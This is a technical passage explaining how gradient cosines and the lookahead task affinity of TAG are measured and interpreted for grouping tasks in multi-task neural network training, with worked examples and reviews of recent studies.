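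Batches add another problem, because the usual approach joins the backward signals of all photographs into one list per task and so compares the tasks only on the same photograph. Suppose two photographs produce identical activations, the smile task makes an error only on one of them, and the mouth task makes an error only on the other. The joined lists have a cosine of 0 because their nonzero entries never overlap. If both errors require the same change to the representation, however, the weight gradients in the last layer are identical and their cosine is 1. Comparing the joined lists also requires labels for both tasks on the same inputs.

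Another shortcut uses only the weight gradients of the last shared layer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, found these sufficient for weighting the tasks' losses. Loss weighting needs only the gradients' lengths, so this result does not show that the cosine for the last layer can replace the cosine for the whole trunk.

### Which examples, and when in training

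If both tasks have labels for the same inputs, using one batch for both shows how they interact in a joint training step. But anything unusual about that batch then affects both gradients. For example, a badly blurred photograph may cause large errors in both tasks and make them look more related than they are. Separate batches avoid this and are better for estimating how the tasks relate in general. To predict whether training on task A helps task B on unseen data, one can compare A's gradient on training data with B's gradient on held-out data.

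Computing the cosine on the same examples at every checkpoint means that any change during training comes from the weights. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, so in networks that use it, an example's gradient depends on the rest of its batch unless the statistics are frozen.

Measuring at one checkpoint is rarely enough, as the single-weight example from Du and colleagues showed. *Form Over Content* repeats its measurement at ten checkpoints of the language model OLMo, from 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. Recording each task's loss alongside the cosine also helps, because once the network has nearly solved a task, that task's gradient comes mostly from the remaining errors.

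### Raw gradients or Adam's updates

The raw gradients describe the two losses but not Adam's steps, which divide the change to each weight $m$ by $\sqrt{v_m}$, where $v_m$ is a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Ignoring Adam's averaging of past gradients, the smile task's share of a joint step changes the mouth loss by about

$$-\eta \sum_m \frac{g_{S,m}\, g_{M,m}}{\sqrt{v_m}}$$

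Dividing each entry of both gradients by the fourth root of $v_m$ makes the cosine match this expression, because each product of entries is then divided by $\sqrt{v_m}$. Dividing both gradients by $\sqrt{v_m}$ instead would divide each product by $v_m$, and the cosine would no longer predict the change in loss.

The rescaled cosine depends on the loss weights. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer et al., 2023) shows that multiplying one task's loss by a constant does not change Adam's updates to that task's head while the trunk is frozen. In the trunk the constant does not cancel, because $v_m$ is built from the square of the tasks' summed gradient. Take again $g_S = (3, 1)$ and $g_M = (1, -2)$, whose raw inner product is 1. On the first joint step $\sqrt{v} = (4, 1)$, and the sum in the formula is $3/4 - 2 = -1.25$, so the smile task's share raises the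 mouth loss. If we multiply the mouth loss by 10 during training, the raw cosine stays the same but $\sqrt{v}$ becomes $(13, 19)$. The sum for the original mouth loss is then $3/13 - 2/19 \approx 0.13$, so the smile task's share lowers that loss.

Raw gradients are therefore easier to compare between studies, while rescaled gradients are better for explaining a particular training run.

### Average the gradients or average the cosines

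With several examples per task, one can average each task's gradients and take one cosine, or take a cosine for every pair of examples and average those. The results can differ greatly. Suppose task A has the per-example gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and task B has $(10, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. The four cosines between an example of A and an example of B are 1, 0, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0. The averaged gradients are $(5, 0.5)$ and $(5, -0.5)$, and their cosine is

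$$\frac{25 - 0.25}{25 + 0.25} \approx 0.98$$

When we average the gradients before taking the cosine, the long gradients dominate the average, and here they agree. Averaging the cosines instead weights every pair of examples equally, so the conflict between the short gradients cancels the agreement between the long ones.

The value 0.98 correctly predicts that a small step for one task helps the other, because training follows the averaged gradient. The mean cosine of 0 describes typical examples. Many studies do something in between, computing one cosine per training batch and averaging the results over many batches. Averaging over batches smooths the plotted curve but does not remove the effect of noise within each batch.

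### Correcting for noise

The gradient of one example has a part common to the whole task and a part specific to that example. In a space with millions of dimensions, the specific parts of two examples tend to be nearly orthogonal. These parts add little to the inner product but make both gradients longer, so they shrink the cosine towards zero.

The cosine between different examples of the same task shows how large this effect is. Its average is the task's coherence, $c_A$ for task A. If the common part has 40% of the length of a typical gradient, the coherence is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. For a task B with a common part of 30%, it is 0.09. Suppose that the common parts of A and B have a cosine of 0.4. The average cosine between an example of A and an example of B is then only $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.048$. Dividing by the square root of the two coherences recovers the original value:

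$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}} = \frac{0.048}{\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.09}} = 0.4$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the measured mean cosine over pairs of examples. *Form Over Content* uses this correction to compare datasets with different answer formats, using 64 examples per dataset. It justifies the correction by assuming that each example's gradient is a dataset-level signal plus independent noise.

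Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average gradients of tasks A and B over all possible examples, with each example's gradient first scaled to length 1. If examples are drawn independently, the expected cosine between tasks is $m_A \cdot m_B$, and the expected coherences are $\lVert m_A\rVert^2$ and $\lVert m_B\rVert^2$. The corrected value therefore estimates the cosine between $m_A$ and $m_B$.

The correction is valid only if the examples in each pair are independent. The coherence must exclude pairs that match an example with itself, because their cosine is always 1. When two tasks use the same photographs, the measurement between tasks should also exclude pairs in which both examples come from the same photograph. All the cosines must use the same weights and the same checkpoint.

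The coherences also need to be well above zero. With coherences of 0.16 and 0.09, an error of 0.01 in the measured cosine becomes an error of 0.08 after correction. When the coherences are near zero, the corrected cosine can exceed 1, or the correction can require the square root of a negative number.

Even after a valid correction, a mean of cosines can differ from the cosine between averaged gradients. In the example with $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, suppose each gradient comes from a type of example that occurs half the time. Both coherences are 0.5, so the corrected value is $0/0.5 = 0$, but the cosine between the averaged gradients is 0.98. The two agree when the length of an example's gradient is unrelated to its direction.

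### How many batches to average

Noise also shrinks the cosine between averaged gradients, though by less as the number of examples grows. If examples have similar gradient lengths and coherence $c$, the expected cosine between two separate averages of $n$ examples from the same task is about

$$r_n = \frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

For the tasks with coherences 0.16 and 0.09, averaging 64 examples gives $r_{64} = 0.92$ and $0.86$. The measured cosine between the tasks would be about $0.4 \times \sqrt{0.92 \times 0.86} \approx 0.36$, compared with 0.048 for single examples and about 0.18 for batches of six. Raising $r_n$ to 0.95 for the less coherent task takes about 190 examples.

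One can draw two separate batches for each task and compute the cosine between their gradients. If this within-task cosine is well below 1, one can average gradients over more batches, or divide the between-task cosine by the square root of the product of the two within-task cosines. This check has to be repeated at later checkpoints, because the within-task cosines change during training.

### What to compare a cosine with

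The baseline for "no relation" is often the cosine between two random directions, which in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The trunk of ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights, so the standard deviation is about 0.0003. Against this baseline, a cosine of 0.01 is more than 30 standard deviations from zero.

This test is too lenient because gradients from one network pass through the same layers and share activations, so they vary mostly in far fewer directions than there are weights. If they varied evenly in 100 directions, the standard deviation of their cosine would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.01 would be unremarkable. In the image classifier discussed earlier, the average cosines between test examples were far above what random directions would produce, even in the first layer.

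Cosines measured between unrelated datasets make a better reference. *Form Over Content* uses 280 pairs of datasets that share neither a task nor a class of answer format. Their cosines had a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so the paper treats values within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. These limits may not apply elsewhere, because the gradients were compressed to 16,384 numbers by a random projection. At that size $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.0078, so the compression alone could account for most of the spread.

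Cosines between examples of the same task give a within-task baseline, which shows roughly how high the cosine between two tasks can be expected to go. When two tasks have the same baseline, the corrected cosine is the between-task cosine divided by that baseline. A between-task cosine of 0.05 is weak if the baseline is 0.5, but about as high as one could expect if the baseline is 0.05.

### Conflict between tasks and conflict between examples

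Elich and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict is specific to multi-task learning. They compared the cosines between gradients of different tasks on the same image with within-task cosines, which are taken between gradients of the same task on different images. They point out that even recognising one cat can resemble several tasks, since one photograph may show only its eyes and another only its paws.

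They used CelebA, a dataset of faces, and two datasets of scenes. Cityscapes has street scenes with two tasks, labelling each pixel by type of object (semantic segmentation) and estimating its depth. NYUv2 has indoor scenes with the same two tasks and a third, predicting the direction each surface faces. They trained both SegNet and DeepLabV3+ on the scene datasets, and a ResNet-18 on CelebA. They measured gradients every five training steps and summarised them by epoch (a full pass through the data). When there were many images or tasks, they sampled eight at random.

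The cosines gave no consistent evidence that conflict is worse between tasks than between images. On Cityscapes, the range of cosines between tasks lay entirely within the range between images. On CelebA, the reverse was mostly true. DeepLabV3+ has more task-specific weights than SegNet, and its cosines varied less both between tasks and between images. The share of individual weights on which two gradients had opposite signs was similar between tasks and between images.

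The lengths of the gradients showed a clearer difference. Elich and colleagues measured it with the magnitude similarity

$$S_{\text{mag}}(g, g') = \frac{2\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert g'\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and about 0.2 when one is ten times longer. On average it was lower between tasks than between images in every setting, and the gap stayed roughly constant during training. They conclude that differences in magnitude, rather than direction, are what mainly distinguishes multi-task from single-task learning, and that the steady gap supports using fixed weights for the tasks' losses.

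Some of the difference in magnitude comes from units. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the loss by 100, which makes its gradient 100 times longer but leaves its direction unchanged. Units cannot explain the result on CelebA, where all attributes use the same kind of loss but differ in difficulty and in how many photographs show them.

The result about direction is weaker, and Elich and colleagues call the comparison indirect and a coarse indicator. Two tasks on one image share all the trunk's activations, while two images in the same task share a head but not their activations. A yes-or-no task also produces conflict between images with opposite labels. The residual is negative for a smiling face and positive for an unsmiling one, so their gradients can oppose each other even if the network uses a single smile detector for both. This lowers the within-task baseline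 regardless of how many mechanisms the task needs.

Elich and colleagues repeated the analysis with averaged gradients and reached the same conclusions, with less variation in some cases. They averaged over the images in a batch when comparing tasks, and over tasks when comparing images. They did not compare two batches of the same task, the baseline needed to judge a cosine between two task gradients. Their experiment does show that a negative cosine between tasks on a single image is not unusual.

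### Values seen in recent studies

Guo and colleagues tracked task gradients during training on NYUD-v2, a version of the indoor dataset with edge detection as a fourth task, and on PASCAL-Context, which has five tasks. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine moved towards zero. In PASCAL-Context, the gradients for semantic segmentation, human body part segmentation and edge detection stayed well aligned, which they attribute to the similarity of these tasks.

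The drift may mean that the tasks come to need different changes to the trunk, but growing gradient noise would produce the same drift. Guo and colleagues trained with batches of four to six images and averaged the measurements over thousands of steps, but averaging does not undo the shrinkage that noise causes in each batch's cosine. If the true cosine stayed at 0.4 while the cosine between gradients from two batches of the same task fell from 0.8 to 0.2 for both tasks, the measured value would fall from 0.32 to 0.08. Measuring the within-task cosines at each checkpoint would distinguish the two explanations.

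Guo and colleagues found no clear link between these cosines and the problem they were studying, in which joint training favours some tasks to the detriment of others. Gradient length was more informative. In the better-performing methods on NYUD-v2, the tasks' gradients came to have similar lengths. A simple rule that weights each loss in inverse proportion to its gradient's length performed about as well as a computationally demanding search for the best weights. With a ResNet-18 on NYUD-v2, average performance was 0.37% above that of single-task networks with the rule and 0.15% below it with the search. The finding on gradient length agrees with Elich and colleagues' result on magnitudes.

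Guo and colleagues also measured the cosine between each task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients. In the better methods, these cosines settled near a common value such as 0.5, which they suggest may be a sign of balanced training. However, if four gradients have equal length and are mutually orthogonal, each has a cosine of exactly $1/\sqrt 4 = 0.5$ with their sum. With four tasks, a value near 0.5 may therefore only mean that the gradients are nearly orthogonal and similar in length.

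Task gradients seem to conflict rarely in large language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) treated different sources of training text as tasks. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains. The cosines started high and then fell, but they seldom went below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between the English domains. Related languages, such as English and German, had higher cosines. Yu and colleagues' projection method, which changes the update only when gradients conflict, performed about the same as mixing the data.

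Li and colleagues formally define a task as in conflict when its gradient has a negative inner product with the sum of all the tasks' gradients, rather than with another task's gradient. By that definition, the earlier pair of gradients with a cosine of −0.96 is not in conflict, because a small joint step still lowers both losses. The difference in definition does not explain why conflict was rare in their experiments, since the cosines they report are pairwise. Noise could make a real conflict look milder, but it would not turn consistently negative cosines into mostly positive ones. A likelier reason for the difference from image networks is that all these "tasks" predict the next token and use the same output layer.

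### What to report with a cosine

A study that reports a gradient cosine should state:

- which weights it covers, whether it is for the whole trunk or single layers, and whether it uses weight gradients or the gradient at the trunk's output
- the loss for each task, including any penalty on the weights, and the weight given to each loss during training
- which examples it uses, whether they are training or held-out data, and whether both tasks use the same ones
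- the checkpoints, with each task's loss at those points
- whether the gradients are raw, rescaled by the optimiser or compressed
- whether averaging comes before or after taking the cosine, and how many examples go into each averaged gradient
- the within-task cosine for each task, computed in the same way, and whether the reported value is corrected for noise
- the cosines of unrelated pairs that serve as the reference for zero, and their spread
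- the lengths of the two gradients

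## Measuring affinity by looking one training step ahead

The gradient cosine predicts whether a very small step for one task would help another. A more direct method is to take a trial step on the trunk along the first task's gradient, measure the change in the other task's loss, and then undo the step. Lookahead affinity is the relative fall in that loss. In 2021, Fifty and colleagues used this measure to build a grouping method called Task Affinity Grouping (TAG).

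### How TAG works

TAG begins by training all the tasks together in one network. To measure affinities at a given training step, it does the following:

1. Run the current batch through the network and record every task's loss.
2. Take a trial step for one task, for example smiling, by moving the trunk from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_S$. Leave all the heads as they are.
3. Run the same batch through the changed trunk and record every task's new loss.
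4. Restore the trunk and repeat for each of the other tasks. Then take the ordinary joint step and continue training.

The affinity of the smile task onto the mouth task is

$$Z_{S\to M} = 1 - \frac{L_M(\theta - \eta g_S,\ \phi_M)}{L_M(\theta,\ \phi_M)}$$

A value of 0.02 means the smile step cut the mouth loss by 2%, and a negative value means the step raised it. Each trial step yields one affinity for every task, so $n$ tasks need $n$ trial steps and give $n^2$ values. Of these, $n$ are self-affinities, which measure how much a task's step lowers its own loss.

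TAG then averages each affinity over every training step, every $n$th step or one stretch of training. Measuring at every tenth step cuts the computation for the trial steps by nine tenths. Averaging matters because single-step values are erratic. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, found this for a version of the score that takes less computation, although its average over training differed little between runs. Finally, TAG chooses the groups with the highest total affinity and trains a new network for each.

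The 2020 and 2021 versions treat the heads differently. In their 2020 paper, Fifty and colleagues updated the mouth head before measuring the new mouth loss. A smile step that did not help the mouth task could then get a positive score because the mouth head had improved. The 2021 definition avoids this by keeping the head fixed. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, object that real training updates the heads and the trunk together, so an affinity measured with frozen heads leaves out part of how tasks interact. They propose proximal inter-task affinity, which measures how updating a group's trunk and heads together affects each task.

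The proximal version needs less compute because it uses steps that training takes anyway, but it is harder to interpret. If a task's own step lowers its loss by 5% and its partner's step raises it by 2%, the group's score for that task is still about 3%, so a positive score within a group doesn't show that the partner helped. Jeong and Yoon prove that when steps are small, a negative score means the partner hurt the task. A large step can raise a task's loss even when its partner is helpful.

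### What the affinity adds to the cosine

To compare the affinity with the cosine, we expand the mouth loss to second order in the step size:

$$Z_{S\to M} \approx \frac{1}{L_M}\Big(\eta\,\lVert g_S\rVert\,\lVert g_M\rVert \cos(g_S, g_M) - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_S^\top H_M\, g_S\Big)$$

Here $H_M$ is the Hessian of the mouth loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the trunk's weights. The last term measures how sharply the mouth loss curves along the smile gradient. The affinity therefore depends on the lengths of the gradients, the size of the target's loss and the curvature, none of which affects the cosine.

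A small example shows how these differences work. Let the trunk have two weights, and let the losses be

$$L_1 = \tfrac12\lVert\theta - (1,0)\rVert^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12\lVert\theta - (1,1)\rVert^2$$

At $\theta = (0,0)$ the losses are 0.5 and 1, the gradients are $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the cosine is 0.71. A trial step of size 0.1 for task 1 moves the trunk to $(0.1, 0)$, where $L_2$ is 0.905, so the affinity of task 1 onto task 2 is 0.095. A step of the same size for task 2 moves the trunk to $(0.1, 0.1)$, where $L_1$ is 0.41, so the affinity of task 2 onto task 1 is 0.18.

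The inner product in the first-order term is the same in both directions, and the two affinities differ mainly because TAG divides by a target loss of 1 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. For very small steps, the ratio of the two affinities is exactly the inverse ratio of the target losses. The asymmetry then reflects only which task has the smaller loss, and is not evidence that task 2 helps task 1 more than the reverse.

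With larger steps, the curvature of the losses also affects the affinity. With a step size of 1.5, the step for task 2 moves the trunk to $(1.5, 1.5)$, where $L_1$ has risen to 1.25. The affinity of task 2 onto task 1 is then −1.5, and that of task 1 onto task 2 is 0.375, so the order of the two affinities has reversed while the cosine is still 0.71. In this example, a step for task 2 helps task 1 only if the step size is below 1. The cosine can't be used to find this limit because it depends only on the gradients at the current weights.

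Fifty and colleagues found cases where curvature affects a real network. They trained a network on MultiFashion, a dataset in which each image contains two overlapping pictures of clothing, to classify both pictures. Early in training, the loss sometimes curved sharply along the gradient for the right-hand picture. When it did, a step for the left-hand picture alone lowered both losses more than a joint step did.

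### Units and solved tasks

TAG measures relative changes in loss so that tasks with different kinds of loss can be compared. Multiplying the mouth loss by 100 leaves the affinity onto the mouth task unchanged, since the losses before and after the step grow by the same factor. But multiplying the smile loss by 100 makes the smile task's trial step 100 times longer. To first order, its affinity onto every other task becomes 100 times larger, and the effect of curvature grows 10,000 times. The affinity therefore depends on the scale of the source's loss but not the target's. Joint training would have the same imbalance, so it makes sense for the affinity to reflect it, but the result then depends on the chosen loss weights as well as the tasks.

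Dividing by the target's loss also exaggerates small changes when that loss is close to zero. In the example, suppose training has reached $\theta = (0.9, 0)$, where task 1 is almost solved with a loss of 0.005. The gradients are $(-0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, -1)$, so the cosine is slightly positive, at 0.10. A step of size 0.1 for task 2 moves the trunk to $(0.91, 0.1)$ and raises $L_1$ to 0.00905. The loss increases by only about 0.004, but the affinity is −0.81. In an average over training, this one step would cancel more than four steps with the initial affinity of 0.18.

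Cross-entropy loss is better behaved than squared error when the loss is near zero. When the network predicts the right answer with near certainty, its cross-entropy loss, gradient and curvature all shrink roughly in proportion to the residual, so their ratios stay finite. With squared error, the loss shrinks with the square of the residual, faster than the gradient does. Recording the losses along with the affinities lets researchers tell whether a negative average comes from real interference or from a few steps with a tiny denominator.

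The self-affinity is a useful yardstick. For a step of size 0.1 at the starting point, both self-affinities are 0.19. Task 2's step therefore helps task 1 about 95% as much as task 1's own step, while task 1's step helps task 2 only half as much as task 2's own. Dividing by the self-affinity cancels the target's loss, and for small steps it leaves

$$\frac{Z_{S\to M}}{Z_{M\to M}} \approx \frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\lVert g_M\rVert}\cos(g_S, g_M)$$

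This ratio still depends on the lengths of both gradients, so it can be high when the source task has a long gradient, even if the two gradients' directions agree only weakly.

### From an affinity matrix to groups

Suppose four tasks have the following average affinities, in percent. Rows show the task used for the trial step, and columns show the task whose loss TAG measures.

| Step for | onto A | onto B | onto C | onto D |
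|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 2 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −2 | – | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 | – |

For a pair, we add the affinities in both directions. Putting A with B and C with D gives $4 + 5 + 6 + 3 = 18$. The other two ways of pairing the tasks score much lower:

| Grouping | Total affinity |
|---|---:|
| A with B, C with D | 18 |
| A with C, B with D | 2 |
| A with D, B with C | 7 |
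| all four together | 9 |

For groups of three or more, TAG scores each task by averaging the affinities onto it from its partners. In the group of four, A receives $(4 + 1 + 3)/3 \approx 2.7$, B and D receive about 1.7 each, and C receives 3, for a total of 9. This total equals the mean of the three pairings' totals, as it would for any matrix, because each of the twelve affinities appears in exactly one pairing and contributes a third of its value to the group of four. The best pairing therefore always scores at least as high as the group of four, however much the tasks help one another.

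The bias against large groups comes from averaging. In the table, A and C help D by 4% and 3%. If training sums the losses, these effects also add to first order, for a total of 7%. But the rule gives D a score of 3.5 in a group with both, lower than the 4 it gets with A alone. Adding a second helpful task therefore never raises a task's score above what it gets with its best partner alone. Under this rule, the reason to form larger groups is a limit on the number of networks.

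TAG also allows a task to help train a network that isn't used for its final prediction. In the example, D receives more help from A than from C. With a budget of three networks, we can keep the two pairs from the best pairing and train a third network on A and D, using it only for D's predictions. This raises the total from 18 to 19. The published rule defines scores for groups of two or more tasks, so a task that trains alone needs a separate convention. A task's affinity with itself would be a poor choice, because it would usually be higher than the affinity from any partner.

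Finding the best set of groups is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the number of tasks grows. Fifty and colleagues note that branch-and-bound search works well when there are few tasks. This method skips whole families of groupings that provably can't beat the best one found so far.

### How mild are the conditions of the guarantee?

The grouping rule assumes that if task $b$ has a higher affinity onto task $a$ than task $c$ does, training $a$ with $b$ will lower the loss of $a$ more than training $a$ with $c$. Fifty and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail even for simple quadratic losses. Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which it is supposed to hold for a single joint training step.

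The loss of $a$ must have a curvature between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in every direction, with $\alpha > 0$. The step size $\eta$ must be at most $1/\beta$, all three gradients must have the same length, and the rejected task $c$ must satisfy

$$\cos(g_a, g_c) \le \frac{\eta}{4}\,\frac{\alpha\beta}{\beta-\alpha} - 1$$

They call these conditions "fairly mild" in the convex setting, on the grounds that the last one holds trivially when the condition number is small enough. The condition number $\kappa = \beta/\alpha$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. At the largest allowed step, $\eta = 1/\beta$, the bound becomes

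$$\cos(g_a, g_c) \le \frac{1}{4(\kappa - 1)} - 1$$

The condition always holds if $\kappa \le 1.125$, when the loss is almost perfectly round. At $\kappa = 1.25$ the bound is 0, so the guarantee applies only if task $c$ does not agree with task $a$ at all. At $\kappa = 2$ the bound is −0.75, and at $\kappa = 10$ it is −0.97, so $c$ must oppose $a$ almost completely. Smaller steps make the bound stricter. This restriction is severe because in practice one often has to choose between two partners that both help.

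Neural networks do not meet the curvature condition anyway. The rescalings of ReLU units described earlier leave the loss unchanged, so the loss is flat along those paths and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. The assumption that gradients have equal lengths is also doubtful. Fifty and colleagues expect tasks with similar losses to have gradients of similar length, but Elich and colleagues found that gradient lengths differed more between tasks than between images of the same task, even on CelebA.

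The conclusion can also fail when all the conditions hold. For example, the loss $L_a = \tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + 2\theta_2^2)$ has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and a largest allowed step of 0.5. At $\theta = (0.6, 0.4)$ the loss is 0.34 and $g_a = (0.6, 0.8)$. With $g_b = (-0.6, -0.8)$ and $g_c = (-0.28, -0.96)$, all three gradients have length 1. The cosine between $g_a$ and $g_c$ is −0.936, well below the bound of −0.75.

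A trial step for $b$ raises $L_a$ from 0.34 to 1.045, and a trial step for $c$ raises it to 1.048, so $b$ has a slightly higher affinity (−2.07) than $c$ (−2.08). But $g_a$ and $g_b$ cancel exactly, so a joint step for $a$ and $b$ leaves $L_a$ at 0.34, while a joint step for $a$ and $c$ lowers it to 0.327. Task $c$ is therefore the better partner for $a$, although the proposition as stated implies that $b$ is.

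The example works because a joint step depends on something that neither trial step measures. For a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, let $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ be the changes in $L_a$ after separate steps for the two tasks. The change after a joint step is

$$\Delta_{a+b} = \Delta_a + \Delta_b + \eta^2\, g_a^\top H\, g_b$$

The affinity of $b$ onto $a$ determines $\Delta_b$, but not the last term. Looking ahead one task at a time accounts for the curvature of the target's loss along each partner's gradient, but not for the interaction between the two steps.

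This interaction becomes negligible when steps are small enough. Jeong and Yoon study that case and prove two theorems about tasks $i$ and $j$ as partners for task $k$. If a joint step with $i$ gives $k$ a higher affinity than a joint step with $j$, then the inner product of $g_i$ with $g_k$ is at least as large as that of $g_j$ with $g_k$. A larger inner product means a lower loss for $k$ after the joint step. Together, the theorems are nearly circular, because joint affinity is defined by the loss after the joint step, but they show that for small steps, ranking partners by affinity gives the same order as ranking them by inner product.

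### The 2021 experiments

Fifty and colleagues tested TAG on nine attributes from CelebA and on five tasks from Taskonomy, a large dataset of indoor scenes. The Taskonomy tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth, finding keypoints, detecting edges and predicting which way surfaces face. Every network was the same size, whether it served one task or all of them.

On Taskonomy, networks trained on TAG's groups had a test loss up to 10.0% lower than a single network trained on all five tasks. They also outperformed separate networks for each task and three methods that adjust the losses or gradients during joint training, including the projection method of Yu and colleagues. Applying that projection within TAG's groups sometimes improved the results further.

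The 10.0% figure overstates the benefit of choosing groups well. Two or three networks of the same size have two or three times as many weights as one, and some of the improvement may come from this extra capacity. Fifty and colleagues also included a baseline of randomly chosen groups, which is a fairer comparison because it uses the same number of networks.

The strongest competing method trains a network for every pair of tasks and estimates the performance of larger groups from the results. TAG performed competitively with this pairwise method and ran 11.6 times faster on Taskonomy. The pairwise method took about 1,850 GPU hours on that dataset, while TAG and grouping by gradient cosine took between 146 and 189. On CelebA, the pairwise method took about 53 GPU hours and the other two took about 2 each.

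Cosine grouping performed exactly as well as TAG on Taskonomy. TAG's 10.0% gain there would therefore be available from gradient directions alone, and gives no evidence that looking ahead improves on the cosine. With only five tasks there are few sensible groupings, so different measures can easily lead to equally good ones.

In their 2020 paper, Fifty and colleagues tested the higher-order effects more directly by comparing the full lookahead with a first-order version, which replaces the trial step with the inner product of the gradients divided by the target's loss. On CelebA, groups from the full version performed better on average than groups from the pairwise method, while groups from the first-order version only matched the pairwise groups. The full version took 5.2 GPU hours and the first-order version 4.26, so skipping the trial steps saved less than a fifth of the time.

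On Taskonomy, both versions took much less time than the pairwise method, at 137 and 100 hours against 778. However, the pairwise method chose better groups when the budget allowed several networks. It measures the performance of pairs directly, whereas affinities predict the performance of every group, even pairs. Fifty and colleagues attribute the pairwise method's advantage to its ability to fall back on the pairs it has measured.

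The CelebA experiments also show that these predictions can be very unreliable for a single task. For one of the nine attributes, the partner that TAG selected was the worst available. A good average over the nine attributes can hide a failure that would matter to anyone who needs that attribute.

### Later tests

Ayman and colleagues repeated the grouping experiment on the same nine CelebA attributes, using a ResNet-18. They trained networks for the possible groups to measure how much each task gained from its partners. The correlation between TAG's affinities and the actual gains of pairs was only 0.16, so the affinities accounted for less than 3% of the variation in gains. The correlation was higher for a set of temperature time series (0.43) and for classifying molecules (0.33), but lower for predicting the use of public transport (0.10).

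Even a weak correlation can lead to reasonable groups, as long as the search avoids the worst ones. With a budget of two networks on CelebA, TAG's groups had a total error of 49.67, which was lower than that of any other grouping method compared and less than 1% above the best possible value of 49.27. With three networks, TAG's error rose to 50.22, while the best possible fell to 48.63. A third network need not increase the error, because the two-network solution is still available, but TAG selected groups that had higher affinity and performed worse.

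On the public transport data, the gap from the best groups found by search grew from about 3% with two networks to about 9% with four. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) reports a similarly weak result on KIBA244, a dataset of interactions between drugs and proteins, where TAG found no grouping that reliably outperformed training all the tasks together.

Ayman and colleagues propose a cheaper score that needs no trial steps. For training with momentum, where each update includes a multiple $\beta_v$ of the previous update $v$, their affinity of task $i$ onto task $j$ is

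$$z_{i\to j} = \frac{g_j \cdot (\eta\, g_i - \beta_v v)}{L_j}$$

This score correlated better with the true gains than TAG's on all four datasets, reaching 0.32 on CelebA, and cut the running time by 9% to 71%. This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that the full lookahead chose better groups than the first-order version, but the two studies measured different things. A correlation over all pairs depends partly on which target tasks gain most overall, whereas grouping depends on which partner is best for each target.

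In joint training, the previous update $v$ is the same whichever task's gradient comes next, so the momentum term adds the same amount to every affinity onto $j$ and leaves the order of $j$'s partners unchanged. The term can raise the correlation across targets, but as long as every task has at least one partner, it doesn't change which groups have the highest total.

### Affinities that change during training

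TAG uses one average affinity per pair of tasks, which assumes that the relations between tasks are stable enough to summarise. Jeong and Yoon dispute this because affinities fluctuate widely during training. In their experiments, affinities also tended to fall as training went on, which suggests that tasks increasingly compete. Grouping tasks by average affinity could therefore pair a task with one that helps it early in training but interferes later.

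They instead regroup the tasks during training while keeping a single network. For each batch, the method updates the network for one group of tasks at a time and tracks the proximal affinities to decide the next groups. On average across eleven Taskonomy tasks, ordinary joint training performed 8.65% worse than single-task networks, and their method performed 1.42% worse.

Updating the tasks in sequence accounts for about six of the seven percentage points of this improvement, and choosing groups by affinity accounts for about one. When Jeong and Yoon put every task in its own group and updated the groups one after another, the network performed 2.48% worse than single-task networks. Grouping by affinity also gave more consistent results across training runs.

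### Why affinity is not task similarity

An average affinity can be reproducible but still depend on the training settings as well as the tasks. In 2020, Fifty and colleagues found that affinities hardly changed when they retrained the network from different initial weights. But in the 2021 experiments, the best groups of CelebA attributes changed with the batch size and the learning rate, even though the photographs and labels stayed the same. An affinity measured at one learning rate may therefore be a poor guide to grouping tasks at another.

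Two tasks that a person would probably call nearly the same can have very different affinities with other tasks. The 2020 paper trained one network on five simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark: reaching, pushing, pressing a button, opening a window and closing a window. Closing a window had a high affinity onto reaching and pushing, while opening a window had a low affinity with all the other tasks. When the network trained on reaching and pushing together with a third task, both improved most with closing a window and did worst with opening one, so the affinities correctly predicted the better partner.

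This is why Fifty and colleagues warn against reading affinity as task similarity. Affinity also depends, like the cosine, on how the network stores its features. For small steps, affinity and the cosine have the same sign, so rescaling ReLU units, as in the earlier example, can make a neutral partner task helpful or harmful without changing any of the network's predictions.

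## Choosing groups when there are many tasks

Nine tasks can form $2^9 - 1 = 511$ groups, because each task is either in a group or out of it and at least one must be in. Twenty tasks can form about a million groups, and 100 tasks about $10^{30}$. Training a separate network on each group is feasible for five tasks (31 groups) but not for fifty, so methods for larger sets train on a small share of the groups and estimate the results for the rest.

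Even with an estimate for every group, finding the best grouping is hard because there are so many ways to divide the tasks. For 42 tasks, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2023) give the number as $3.57 \times 10^{37}$ in *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction*.

### Effects that pairs do not show

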